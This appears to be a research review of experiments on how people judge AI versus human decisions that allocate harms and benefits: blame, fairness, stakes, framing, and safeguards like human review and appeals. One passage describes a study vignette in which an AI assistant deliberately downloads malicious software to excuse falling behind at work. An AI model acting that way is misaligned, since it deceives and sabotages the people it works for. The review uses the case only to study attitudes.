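In another experiment, published in 2022, participants judged the fairness of decisions about policing, school admissions and matching refugees with places to live. A machine alone made some decisions, humans alone made others, and the rest combined a machine's predictions with human judgment. Participants rated decisions by machines alone least fair and those that combined machine predictions with a lot of human involvement most fair. The order was similar in all three settings.

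Policing was the setting most likely to burden the people it targeted, and participants rated decisions there as less fair overall. But they rated human decisions especially low, so the gap between human and machine ratings was smaller. This is evidence against an extra penalty for AI when decisions cause harm.

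## Do people blame an AI more than a human when its decision injures someone?

People tend to judge an AI more harshly than a human when it physically injures someone by accident, but often less harshly when it discriminates. Either judgment can differ from what they thought of the AI beforehand, so someone who was happy for a driverless van to deliver their groceries may still condemn it for hitting a pedestrian. Most experiments on blame cover only harmful outcomes, so they can't show whether an AI also gets less credit than a human for a good outcome. The few that include a good outcome don't show a consistent extra penalty for harm.

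### Intentions and outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) compared reactions to humans and machines doing the same things in dozens of short stories. They randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about either a person or a machine, with 150 to 200 people reading each version. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was.

In one story, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Participants liked the driver more than the driverless car and judged the driver's action more favourably. They also thought the accident was more harmful when the car was driverless, although the injury was the same. They also judged an autonomous excavator more harshly than a human operator for digging through a grave that neither had noticed.

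For some actions that looked deliberate, people instead judged the human more harshly. In another story, a family's cleaner or cleaning robot wipes the bathroom floor with an old national flag and throws it away. Participants judged the human's action to be more wrong and much more intentional than the robot's.

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People may excuse a driver's accident as bad luck but blame the same accident in a driverless car on a defect. A human cleaner who uses a flag as a rag can seem contemptuous, but few people would suspect a robot of contempt.

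To describe this pattern, the researchers fitted a statistical model to more than 27,000 responses. With each rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the model estimates how wrong people find an action from how harmful and intentional they think it is:

wrongness = constant + a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention

The last term allows harm to count for more when an action seems intentional. According to the estimates, going from no harm to extreme harm raises wrongness by these amounts:

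human: 0.182 + 0.513 × intention

machine: 0.345 + 0.303 × intention

The table shows the results for three levels of perceived intention.

| Perceived intention | Effect of harm, human | Effect of harm, machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (almost accidental) | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 (almost fully deliberate) | 0.64 | 0.62 |

When an action seems almost accidental, harm counts about 1.6 times as much against a machine as against a human. It counts equally against both when perceived intention is about 0.78, and slightly more against the human above that. The slogan about intentions and outcomes is too strong, because people also judge a harmful machine more severely when its action seems intentional. They judge humans and machines differently mainly when the action seems accidental.

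The model treats harm and intention as fixed features of each story, which Hidalgo and colleagues call a "heroic assumption". Participants rated both differently depending on whether a human or a machine had acted. Someone might rate a driverless car's accident as both more harmful and more wrong because they dislike driverless cars, so the model can't show that perceived harm caused the moral judgment. Differences in perceived intention mostly explained why people judged humans more harshly for acting unfairly, but not why they judged machines more harshly for causing physical harm.

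A dismissal or a fine is usually deliberate so, going by the model, people would judge an AI about as harshly as a manager for imposing one. A false accusation of fraud looks more like an accident, for which people should judge an AI more harshly than a human. This may be another reason why people judged the AI more favourably than the manager for the dismissals in Choi and Chao's study, but less favourably than human staff in Treyger and colleagues' case of an innocent claimant.

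People may also expect machines to make fewer mistakes. In *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023), 541 Americans read about either a patient who died after brain surgery or a failed lawsuit to recover their own life savings. They rated the AI surgeon or jury 2.28 out of 5 for fairness and the human surgeon or jury 2.72.

Participants reacted more strongly when the AI seemed to perform inconsistently, which made it seem less fair. But they were also more lenient because they thought the AI had less control over the outcome. A hospital that advertises its AI as almost infallible might therefore make patients angrier when it fails.

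### Sacrificing one person to save several

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, with 316 participants in total, about a choice over who gets hurt. A runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

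Three further studies in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found a similar difference. People blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. They seem to have applied the do-no-harm principle more strictly to the human, the opposite of what one would expect if they held machines to a special standard for imposing harm.

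The finding may not be very robust. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction. The robot's appearance also matters, since people judge robots that look human more as they judge humans.

People also care about more than how many people a robot saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which a robot or a human had to choose whom to rescue after an accident and could not avoid the choice by doing nothing. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. An AI that allocates harm might therefore be criticised for ignoring what people deserve, even if it minimises the number of victims.

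### The objection to weighing only consequences

In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue that people expect algorithms to maximise a measurable outcome, such as profit or lives saved, and ignore everything else. Many people find this unacceptable in a moral decision because they also care about rules such as telling the truth and not harming others. In the first study, 707 participants considered a health insurer's decisions. On a five-point scale, they rated an algorithm an average of 0.83 points more likely than an employee to decide by maximising outcomes.

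In the second study, 706 people said how likely they would be to leave the insurer if it replaced a human decision-maker with an algorithm. They were least likely to leave if the algorithm chose who received advertisements (1.81 out of 5) and most likely if it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine (3.38). Across the seven decisions, people were generally more inclined to leave when they thought the decision was more morally significant.

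A larger experiment tested whether people would object to a human who decided the same way. All 1,605 participants read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines to cover. Some also read that the insurer would train this decision-maker to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how likely participants were to leave the insurer, excluding those who failed a comprehension check.

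| | Employee | Algorithm | AI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of such training | 2.10 | 2.91 | 0.81 |
| Trained to weigh only costs and benefits | 2.66 | 3.08 | 0.42 |

The training made participants much more wary of the employee and slightly more wary of the algorithm, so the AI penalty fell by about half. This suggests that much of the objection to the algorithm came from people's assumptions about how it would decide. But the description of the training may also have made the whole company seem callous, and participants may have been reacting partly to that.

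People can have moral objections to an algorithm even when it hands out something good. In two other studies, Dietvorst and Bartels asked people whether they preferred a person or an equally accurate algorithm to allocate six benefits, ranging from shop coupons to a helicopter rescue during a flood. On a scale from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm), the average preference in the first of these studies was 4.41 for the least morally significant benefit and 3.09 for the most morally significant. However, rescuing one group from a flood leaves another group waiting, so participants may also have thought about harm.

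These results can be reconciled with the runaway train experiments, in which people blamed a robot for not saving the larger number. Someone can think that a machine should not make such decisions and still expect it to save as many lives as possible if it does. The insurer also weighs health against money, which many people find more objectionable than weighing some lives against others.

People may be more comfortable with an AI that enforces a rule humans have already agreed on. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more positively than humans in this role. An example is checking whether a clothing company's suppliers use forced labour. Consumers preferred the AI because they thought it was less likely to have ulterior motives, such as protecting a profitable contract.

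If the same is true of public agencies, citizens might object less to an AI that applies a fixed penalty for a late tax return than to one that decides whether the taxpayer had a good excuse. An AI could then allocate harms without strong objections, as long as people thought someone else had made the moral decision. Research on consumers can only suggest this, because a taxpayer who has to pay a fine may react differently from a customer judging a company.

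### Less outrage at discrimination

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran six studies on sexism, racism and ageism in hiring. Their participants included a broad sample of people in the UK and workers at Norwegian technology firms. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less likely to think the algorithm was prejudiced.

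People were also more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after reading about discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. If they think the algorithm has no reason to be unfair, they may take its decisions as evidence that the stereotype is true. The lack of outrage could therefore hurt the victims by reducing pressure on the company and by making the unfair treatment seem deserved.

Hidalgo and colleagues found a similar but fairly weak pattern in stories about job screening, university admissions, pay rises and policing. In several of the stories, participants thought discrimination by a human was more wrong and more harmful than the same discrimination by a machine. The difference was largest for university admissions, especially when the applicants were African American or Hispanic. Participants still did not want to replace the human with a machine.

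An experiment on risk assessments produced the opposite result. Participants judged an algorithm's assessments more harshly than a human's, although the two were equally accurate and equally biased, and biased mistakes tended to widen the gap. The results may conflict because the researchers measured different things. Participants here judged whether the assessments were acceptable, whereas outrage is anger at a wrongdoer. People may be less angry at a biased algorithm and still be less willing to accept its decisions.

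People who are less outraged by an algorithm's decision may still disapprove of it. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, participants from across the political spectrum condemned hiring and bail algorithms that favoured historically privileged groups. The experiments did not compare these algorithms with a human recruiter or judge.

### Who else gets the blame?

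People who don't blame an AI may blame the people who developed or used it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 participants across three studies how much blame an AI, its developers and its users deserved for a harmful decision. When the AI's explanation showed that it had decided by race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more.

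Participants blamed developers more when a decision seemed unfair, and users more when it seemed harmful. Perceived unfairness and harm made little difference to how much they blamed the AI. That depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who did blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans. Average scores can hide this split. If half of the participants give an AI 0 out of 6 for blame and the other half give it 6, the average is a moderate 3, even though nobody gave that score.

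The finding that harm hardly affects blame for an AI is compatible with the results of Hidalgo and colleagues, whose participants judged machines largely by the harm they caused. The two teams measured different things. A person can think it was terrible that a driverless car injured someone without thinking that the car deserves blame.

That person may direct some of their anger at the company that put the car on the road. Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants held a company more responsible for an offensive advertisement if an AI had designed it than if a human employee had. An employer who uses an AI to choose whom to dismiss may therefore attract more blame than one who leaves the choice to a manager. Researchers who asked participants only about the AI would not measure the blame directed at the company.

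Blame can also spread from one AI to others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told participants about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with about 720 people, reading about this lowered participants' opinions of other assistants of the same kind, by about the same amount whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human.

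The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. The AI's wrongdoing lowered opinions of AIs as a group, but the human's wrongdoing did not lower opinions of humans as a group. People judged the named AI less harshly than the named human. The comparison between the groups is somewhat uneven, because participants knew many humans and so had much more evidence about humans than about AIs.

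Manoli and colleagues also describe earlier research closer to the allocation of benefits, including 13 experiments in which more than 3,000 participants read about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinions of other AIs with similar duties more than a human's mistake lowered their opinions of other humans. A faulty system that wrongly refuses housing benefit in one city could therefore damage trust in a better system elsewhere, even if people don't blame the faulty system more than they would blame an official.

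### Comparisons with a good outcome

One of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories had versions with good and bad outcomes. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm has to choose between two plans. One has a 50% chance of saving everyone, and the other is certain to save half the town.

When the risky plan failed and many people died, participants judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician. They also judged the algorithm more harshly when the plan succeeded and everyone survived, so the deaths can't be the only reason. Hidalgo and colleagues compared the two separately for each outcome, so their results don't establish whether the difference in judgment was larger after the failure.

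When the decision-maker chose to save half the town for certain, participants judged the algorithm and the politician about equally. This choice comes closest to deliberately allocating harm, since it leaves about 5,000 people without help. Participants may have objected more to a machine gambling with lives than to a machine deciding not to save some people. Stories about a forest fire and a hurricane produced similar results.

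The discrimination stories also had a version in which a new manager or algorithm treated people fairly after the previous system had discriminated against them. Participants tended to give the human more credit than the AI for this, most clearly when the story was about police officers or police robots treating innocent people fairly. They had also condemned the human more for discriminating, so the extra penalty for AI was negative, as it was for Yalcin and colleagues' customers. Most of the differences were small.

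People assign credit and blame differently even when no AI is involved. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on errors by robots, cites evidence that people spread responsibility for good events among more people than they do for bad events. So people who blame an AI more for wrongly refusing loans than they credit it for correctly approving them may be treating it just as they would a loan officer.

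## Is it the harm that people object to, or the stakes, the wording and the errors?

People object more to AI in serious decisions than in trivial ones, and this may explain much of why they seem to object especially to AI imposing harms. Researchers who compare dismissals with bonuses change the stakes along with the harm, and often also change the wording and the kind of mistake the AI could make. Few experiments separate these factors, and nobody seems to have run one of the simplest tests.

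### Serious decisions

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 German students imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should provide a service. They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. A success earned them €4, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average. Each student considered one of six services and, before choosing, rated how serious the decision was from 0 to 10.

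| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reading medical scans | 9.42 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 24% |

For the three most serious services, 49% chose the expert, compared with 29% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people have more reason to pick the better option when a mistake could kill someone.

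There were only about 24 students per service, and the services differ in more than seriousness. When the experiment ran in November 2020, people were used to computers forecasting the weather but not to computers driving cars. To look for other explanations, the researchers tested all ten ways of splitting the six services into two groups of three. Only the split by seriousness produced a significant difference, but a split by how established the technology was came close (p = 0.056). The researchers also cite an earlier study in which the severity of an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, made no difference.

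A follow-up, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), removed most of these complications by keeping the task the same. In the study, 150 students chose between a management consultant and a computer program for advice on a business decision, with the same success rates as before. When the decision hardly mattered to the company, 17% chose the consultant, compared with 31% when success would greatly raise profits and failure could destroy the company. This difference also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

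Neither experiment shows whether people object more to AI making decisions that could do serious harm than ones that could bring serious benefits, because the possible gains and losses grew together. A medical scan, for instance, can save a life if it is read correctly and lead to a death if it is misread. A better experiment would vary the possible gain and the possible loss separately. For example, it could compare a decision that could greatly enrich a company but not hurt it with one that could ruin the company but not help it.

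People also seem to object to AI allocating serious benefits. Dietvorst and Bartels found that people leaned further towards a human when the benefit was a helicopter rescue than when it was a shop coupon. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. Its 358 American participants each read about an AI doing one of eight tasks. Four tasks offered a reward and four imposed a punishment, and two of each were serious. Participants said whether the AI would make good and fair decisions, whether using it was appropriate and whether they would be comfortable with it deciding about them. The table gives the average score for each pair of tasks, on a scale from −3 to 3.

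| | Reward | Punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.19 (preventive care, tumour detection) | −0.10 (job probation, tax audit) | 0.29 |
| Low stakes | 0.90 (seat upgrade, early access to an app) | 0.69 (moving passengers off a full flight, deleting fake reviews) | 0.21 |

Raising the stakes lowered the score by about 0.7 points, while switching from a reward to a punishment lowered it by about 0.25. People were more comfortable with an AI imposing a low-stakes punishment than with one giving a high-stakes reward. Nobody rated a human doing the same tasks, so we can't tell from these scores whether people judge AI more harshly than humans.

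Even the small gap between rewards and punishments is hard to interpret. In a preliminary survey, people rated the two trivial punishments as more serious than the two trivial rewards, so stakes could explain the gap in the bottom row. Stakes can't explain the gap in the top row, where the rewards were more serious, but that gap comes mostly from one task, job probation.

### One hundred places for 150 applicants

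Suppose a university has 100 places and 150 qualified applicants, and an AI ranks them all. The university can announce that the AI chose 100 people to admit or that it chose 50 to turn away, but the list is the same. When a good is scarce, giving it to one person means withholding it from another, so an AI that allocates school places or kidneys also decides who goes without. The exception is when there is enough for everyone, as when a lender can approve every reliable borrower.

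If the university had already given all 150 a provisional place, the unlucky 50 would lose something they had, but that would change the facts as well as the wording. With insurance, the wording can change while the facts stay the same. A company can charge everyone £500 and add £100 for high-risk customers, or charge everyone £600 and take off £100 for low-risk ones. Each customer pays the same either way. In a preliminary survey by Meyer and colleagues, people thought an AI's decision was more serious when it added a surcharge than when it gave a discount. The survey didn't say that the final prices were equal, and only about 44 people rated each task. But if wording can change how serious a decision seems, researchers who change only the wording may also be changing the perceived stakes.

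Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, tested the effect of wording on decisions that didn't involve an AI. They showed 747 American online workers ten pairs of imaginary people. Some participants chose which person should receive a service, and others chose which should have it taken away. In both versions, one person ended up with the service and the other without it.

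The wording significantly affected which kinds of people participants chose for a small tuition grant or for relief from mild pain. For example, participants favoured people with no criminal record more when giving out tuition grants than when taking them away. The wording made no significant difference for housing or life-saving treatment. People may pay less attention to wording when a life or a home is at stake. If so, wording can't explain much of the objection to AI in the most serious decisions, though this experiment measured whom people chose, not how they judged an allocator.

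Other researchers have combined loss framing with a choice between a human and an AI, but their participants were deciding about their own money. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024), 200 students first earned money through a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and might lose €3 of it on an investment. The others received €2 and might gain €3, so everyone finished with either €2 or €5. A computerised adviser gave them a 70% chance of the better result, and a human expert gave them 60%. Of the students who might lose money, 23% chose the human, compared with 9% of those who might gain it (p = 0.007).

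*Humans’ Use of AI Assistance* reports the reverse. Participants who earned money for good performance strongly preferred to delegate a task to a human assistant, even when the AI had done better. Those who lost money for poor performance delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The paper attributes this to people being more aware of the situation when they face a loss.

Different starting points may explain some of the conflict. Almost all of Bizer and colleagues' students chose the algorithm when they could gain, so a possible loss could increase the preference for humans far more than reduce it. The two groups also faced different choices, since one picked an adviser with known odds and the other handed over a task. The German result needs repeating elsewhere, because it comes from the same laboratory, and some of the same authors, as both experiments on serious decisions.

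### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the cleanest test of wording, in which people judge an identical allocation made by either a human or an AI and described as either a gain or a loss. Choi and Chao crossed human and AI decision-makers with good and bad news, but they changed the outcome itself. Hüholt and Szech came closer with their donation vouchers, but measured whether people would delegate a choice, not how they judged an AI's decision. *The Fairness Fair* (2023) calls for research on how framing affects perceived fairness, and notes that recent work on algorithms for dividing goods and chores is mostly theoretical.

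The university example would suit such a test. All participants would read that 150 people applied for 100 places and that 50 will not get one. They would also read that the decision-maker scored every applicant by the same criteria, and how accurate its past decisions were. Half would be told that the decision-maker was an admissions officer, and half that it was an AI. Within each group, half would read that the decision-maker "selected the 100 applicants who will be admitted" and half that it "selected the 50 applicants who will be turned away". Participants would then rate how fair the decision was and say whether they would accept it if they were applicants.

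If the AI penalty were larger in the version about turning people away, the wording would have to be the reason. Giving all 150 applicants a provisional place, so that 50 lose theirs, could help separate the effect of wording from that of real losses. If the penalty grew only when applicants lost provisional places, that would suggest that people mind an AI taking things away. Replacing the university places with places on a weekend pottery course could help separate wording from stakes. If the penalty were larger for the university under both wordings, stakes would be the better explanation.

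The experiment would need to be large. Loss framing changed dictators' offers by about 0.18 standard deviations in Cochard and Flage's review, so an extra penalty of 0.2 standard deviations would be a reasonable target. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups requires about 390 people in each. Estimates of an interaction have more random error, so the same chance of detecting one of that size requires about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. Many experiments on AI and harm have only a few hundred participants, so a result of "no significant difference" from one of them is weak evidence that wording or harm doesn't matter.

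### Wrongful penalties and wrongful refusals

An AI that wrongly fines someone £200 leaves them as badly off as one that wrongly refuses them a £200 refund. But people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, and the refusal can look like an omission. They might therefore object more to an AI that issues fines than to one that decides refunds because wrongful fines seem worse than wrongful refusals, even if they are no more common and cost people no more.

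Meyer and colleagues tested a version of this idea using a problem they call multiplicity, in which several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 taxpayers, and they share 40 of these mistakes. Each model is then wrong about 60 people whom the other gets right, so they disagree about 120 people. Whether one of those 120 is audited depends on which model the tax office happened to pick. Such disagreement can be common. In one dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, equally good models of a simple type disagreed about 44% of the people.

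After participants rated their assigned task, they read that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but reached different conclusions about some people. They then answered the same questions again. The researchers expected participants to think the AI was less fair once they learned about this disagreement, particularly if the AI imposed punishments.

The news made no significant difference overall, and there was no sign that it mattered more for punishments than for rewards (p = 0.58). Participants became slightly less confident that the AI's decisions would be good and fair, but slightly more willing to see it used. This is some evidence against the idea that people are especially troubled by arbitrary penalties. However, multiplicity is abstract, and participants read that the models might give different results for the same person, not that a particular person had been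 wrongly punished. The innocent claimant in Treyger and colleagues' survey was a much more vivid example of a mistake.

Participants also compared pairs of methods for settling the disagreements. They chose a human expert in 80% of the pairs that included one, and random selection in 28% of the pairs that included it. The stakes again mattered more than the harm, since the preference for a human was about 10 percentage points stronger for serious tasks than for trivial ones but practically identical for punishments and rewards.

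Participants did show one difference between punishments and rewards when the models disagreed. They were more willing to give the person the benefit of the doubt if the task involved a reward (by about 16 percentage points, going by the reported test statistics), and about 18 points more willing to settle on the worse outcome for the person if it was a punishment. This is not the difference we would expect if people were stricter about imposing penalties.

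The tasks may explain this. One of the "rewards" was further testing for patients who might have a tumour, and missing a tumour is an omission that could kill someone. Most of the punishments were mild, and the AI could not impose the worst consequences by itself. A taxpayer faced a penalty only if human investigators confirmed the fraud, and an employee on probation could lose their job only after a human review. The experiment therefore shows that people can worry more about an omission than an act when the omission is more dangerous, but it gives little evidence of how they would react to an AI that issues fines by itself.

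### Faster welfare decisions, more wrongful refusals

People may also judge an AI's mistakes differently if those mistakes could harm them. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a program that scored welfare applications for risk and sent high-scoring ones to staff for closer review. It disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), and the city suspended it in 2025. Residents who never claimed welfare had little reason to fear being wrongly flagged.

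In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how many extra wrongful refusals they would tolerate for faster decisions. In the first study, officials took eight weeks to decide on a claim. The AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly refused 5% to 30% more people. Participants rated each of the 36 combinations from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The second study asked similar questions about Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes.

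Saving a week moved American participants towards the AI a little under half as much as five extra percentage points of wrongful refusals moved them away. One week therefore offset about 2.4 percentage points of wrongful refusals. In Britain, the two effects were about equal, so a week offset about 5 percentage points. The other figures in the table are points on the scale from 0 to 100.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
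|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful refusals that cancel out a week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants less willing than others to use the AI | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' willingness | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 | 0.9 (not significant) |

These exchange rates show which changes would leave someone's preference unchanged, but they don't measure approval of the AI, because that person might prefer an official throughout. When the AI was as fast and accurate as officials, British participants rated it 45.4 on average, slightly below the neutral point of 50. The rates are also imprecise, because "5% more" wrongful refusals could mean five more for every 100 applicants or one more for every 20 that officials already make.

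Some participants predicted how the other group would answer. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to use the AI, even in Britain, where accurate predictions earned a small payment. Having claimed other benefits or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference. Claimants in Britain predicted non-claimants' answers almost perfectly. An average of public opinion can therefore hide the objections of the people an AI is most likely to harm, and well-meaning outsiders may not be able to guess those objections.

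Claimants' greater reluctance to use AI in the first two studies probably doesn't come from minding wrongful refusals more than non-claimants do. In the third study, 800 American participants chose between pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and they gave wrongful refusals slightly less weight too. Their reluctance may come from experience of the welfare system or a wish to explain their circumstances to a person, but Dong and colleagues didn't test these possibilities.

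All three studies varied only mistakes that hurt applicants. A welfare system can also err by paying people who don't qualify, which benefits them at the taxpayer's expense. If people would accept many more wrongful payments than wrongful refusals from an AI, but the gap was smaller for an official, that would be good evidence that they hold the AI's harmful mistakes to a stricter standard.

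## Do people demand more safeguards before an AI may impose a harm?

People accept AI more readily when a human makes the final decision, when the system gives reasons and when someone can challenge the result. But they want these safeguards for many kinds of decisions, including who gets a school place or a parking permit. No study clearly shows that people demand more safeguards because an AI is imposing a harm, and some evidence suggests that they don't.

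Researchers can measure a legitimacy threshold by finding which safeguards a proposal needs to win majority support. In an invented example, 55% of people would accept an AI that awards housing grants, and 40% would accept one that fines landlords. A right of appeal adds 5 percentage points to either figure, and human review adds 10. The grants already have a majority, but the fines need both safeguards to reach one. The threshold is therefore higher for fines, even though each safeguard adds the same amount of support in both cases.

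People might demand just as many safeguards for a human inspector, though. Few experiments on safeguards compare both AI with human decision-makers and helpful with harmful decisions.

### Human control over help and punishment

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test. It analysed fairness ratings collected in July 2021 from 3,930 people in a random sample of the German population. In three of the four areas it covered, the decision could help or burden someone. An employer hired people or dismissed them during their probation, an employment agency offered support or cut payments, and a bank offered exclusive products or restricted credit. The fourth, early release from prison, had no punitive version because the researchers thought it too problematic to show people.

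In some versions, a computer program decided alone. In others, an employee decided after receiving either a recommendation or only information from the program. People thought a recommendation followed by a human decision was about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than a decision by the program alone. They thought helping was fairer than punishing in the job and unemployment scenarios, but not in the banking ones.

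These results show that people want a human involved and dislike some punitive decisions, but not that they want a human more when the decision is punitive. Kern and colleagues tested whether the preference for a human varied between the four areas, but didn't report whether it varied between helping and punishing. People objected especially strongly to full automation for jobs and prison. The prison scenario was only about releasing people early, so people can apparently want human control even when a decision benefits the recipient.

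*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports the experiment mentioned earlier on policing, school admissions and refugee placement. The police decision, the harshest of the three, was whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons. The 1,598 participants, all American online workers, rated the procedures from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). In one version, an official always consulted the algorithm and also analysed the case themselves. In another, the official usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes analysed the case themselves.

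| | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm, human always checks | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes checks | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |
| Gain from always checking | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The last row is the rating for an algorithm whose work a human always checks, minus the rating for the algorithm alone. People valued the human check about equally in all three areas, and no more for the searches than for the school places. This is evidence against the idea that people especially demand human control over harmful decisions. However, a search burdens the people searched and may protect their neighbours, and participants may have been thinking of either group.

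Every procedure also scored above the midpoint of the scale, including searches that no officer could veto. If a score above the midpoint is enough, these participants didn't require human involvement. The Germans in Kern and colleagues' survey were more sceptical, and chose the two lower answers more often than the two higher ones. The samples and questions differed, so neither result shows the minimum safeguards that people in general require.

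### Reasons, hearings and appeals

People value other safeguards besides a human in the loop. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,213 US adults each assessed five proposals for a government algorithm that varied at random in nine ways. People found an algorithm more acceptable if those affected received notice, an explanation and the option of a hearing, and if a human took part in the decision. The policy area mattered most when people judged whether the system was fair or acceptable, while accuracy mattered most when they judged whether it was efficient.

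Support depended on the policy area, which suggests that some proposals would need more safeguards than others to win the same support, though not necessarily the harmful ones. Haim and Yogev concentrated on the average effect of each safeguard across all the proposals, which could hide a difference between harms and benefits. If a hearing added 2 points of support for a grant and 12 for a penalty, the average would be 7, the same as if it added 7 for both.

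Officials seem to have similar preferences. According to *AI in the Public Eye*, 932 Finnish civil servants thought automated assessments in child welfare were considerably more legitimate when the authority disclosed its use of an algorithm and when a human was involved.

Good reasons can partly make up for the lack of a human decision-maker. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 people in Germany read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. Either a human or an automated system decided. Some participants saw only the decision. Others also read that it followed the applicable regulations, saw the general criteria, or got reasons specific to the case, which explained either what had led to the decision or what would have changed it.

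Reasons specific to the case made both human and automated decision-makers seem fairer, but they helped the automated system more, which narrowed the gap in perceived fairness and in some cases effectively closed it. General criteria helped less, so an agency that sends everyone the same list of rules may gain little acceptance. All three decisions were about granting a request, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people need better reasons for a penalty.

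In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that a hearing and more understandable decisions also reduced the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts that the AI would give people enough chance to speak, or understand their point of view, mattered less. So a hearing might reassure people partly because they think it helps the judge get more facts right.

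The clearest evidence on losing the right to challenge a decision comes from the British experiment by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025). *Artificial Intelligence in Government* analysed responses from 1,198 people who each read about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. In some descriptions, humans did the work. In others, an AI did it faster and more consistently. The rest added a warning to this favourable description of the AI, for example that people could hardly challenge its decisions.

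Compared with the human version, the favourable description raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, and it also raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to 4.50. With any of the warnings, about two-thirds or more of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

The table shows how much the warning about challenges mattered in each area by comparing it with the favourable description. The differences are implied by the published results.

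| | Tax | Welfare | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust in government | −0.98 | −0.87 | −0.79 |
| Change in sense of losing control | +1.09 | +0.91 | +0.58 |

Participants reacted least to the warning about bail, where a mistake can keep someone in jail. If people had a higher threshold for harms, one would expect that warning to get the largest reaction. Most participants probably pay tax and don't expect to need bail, so self-interest may explain some of the difference. The tax warning was also more colourful, describing a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". There is no sign of a higher threshold for harms in this experiment, but it wasn't a precise test of one.

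### Trading safeguards for accuracy

People who say a safeguard matters may still give it up for something else. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), 73% of respondents were concerned that the government would reveal little about how its algorithms worked, and 65% about a lack of public involvement. When experiments force people to choose, safeguards seem to matter less to them than these survey answers suggest.

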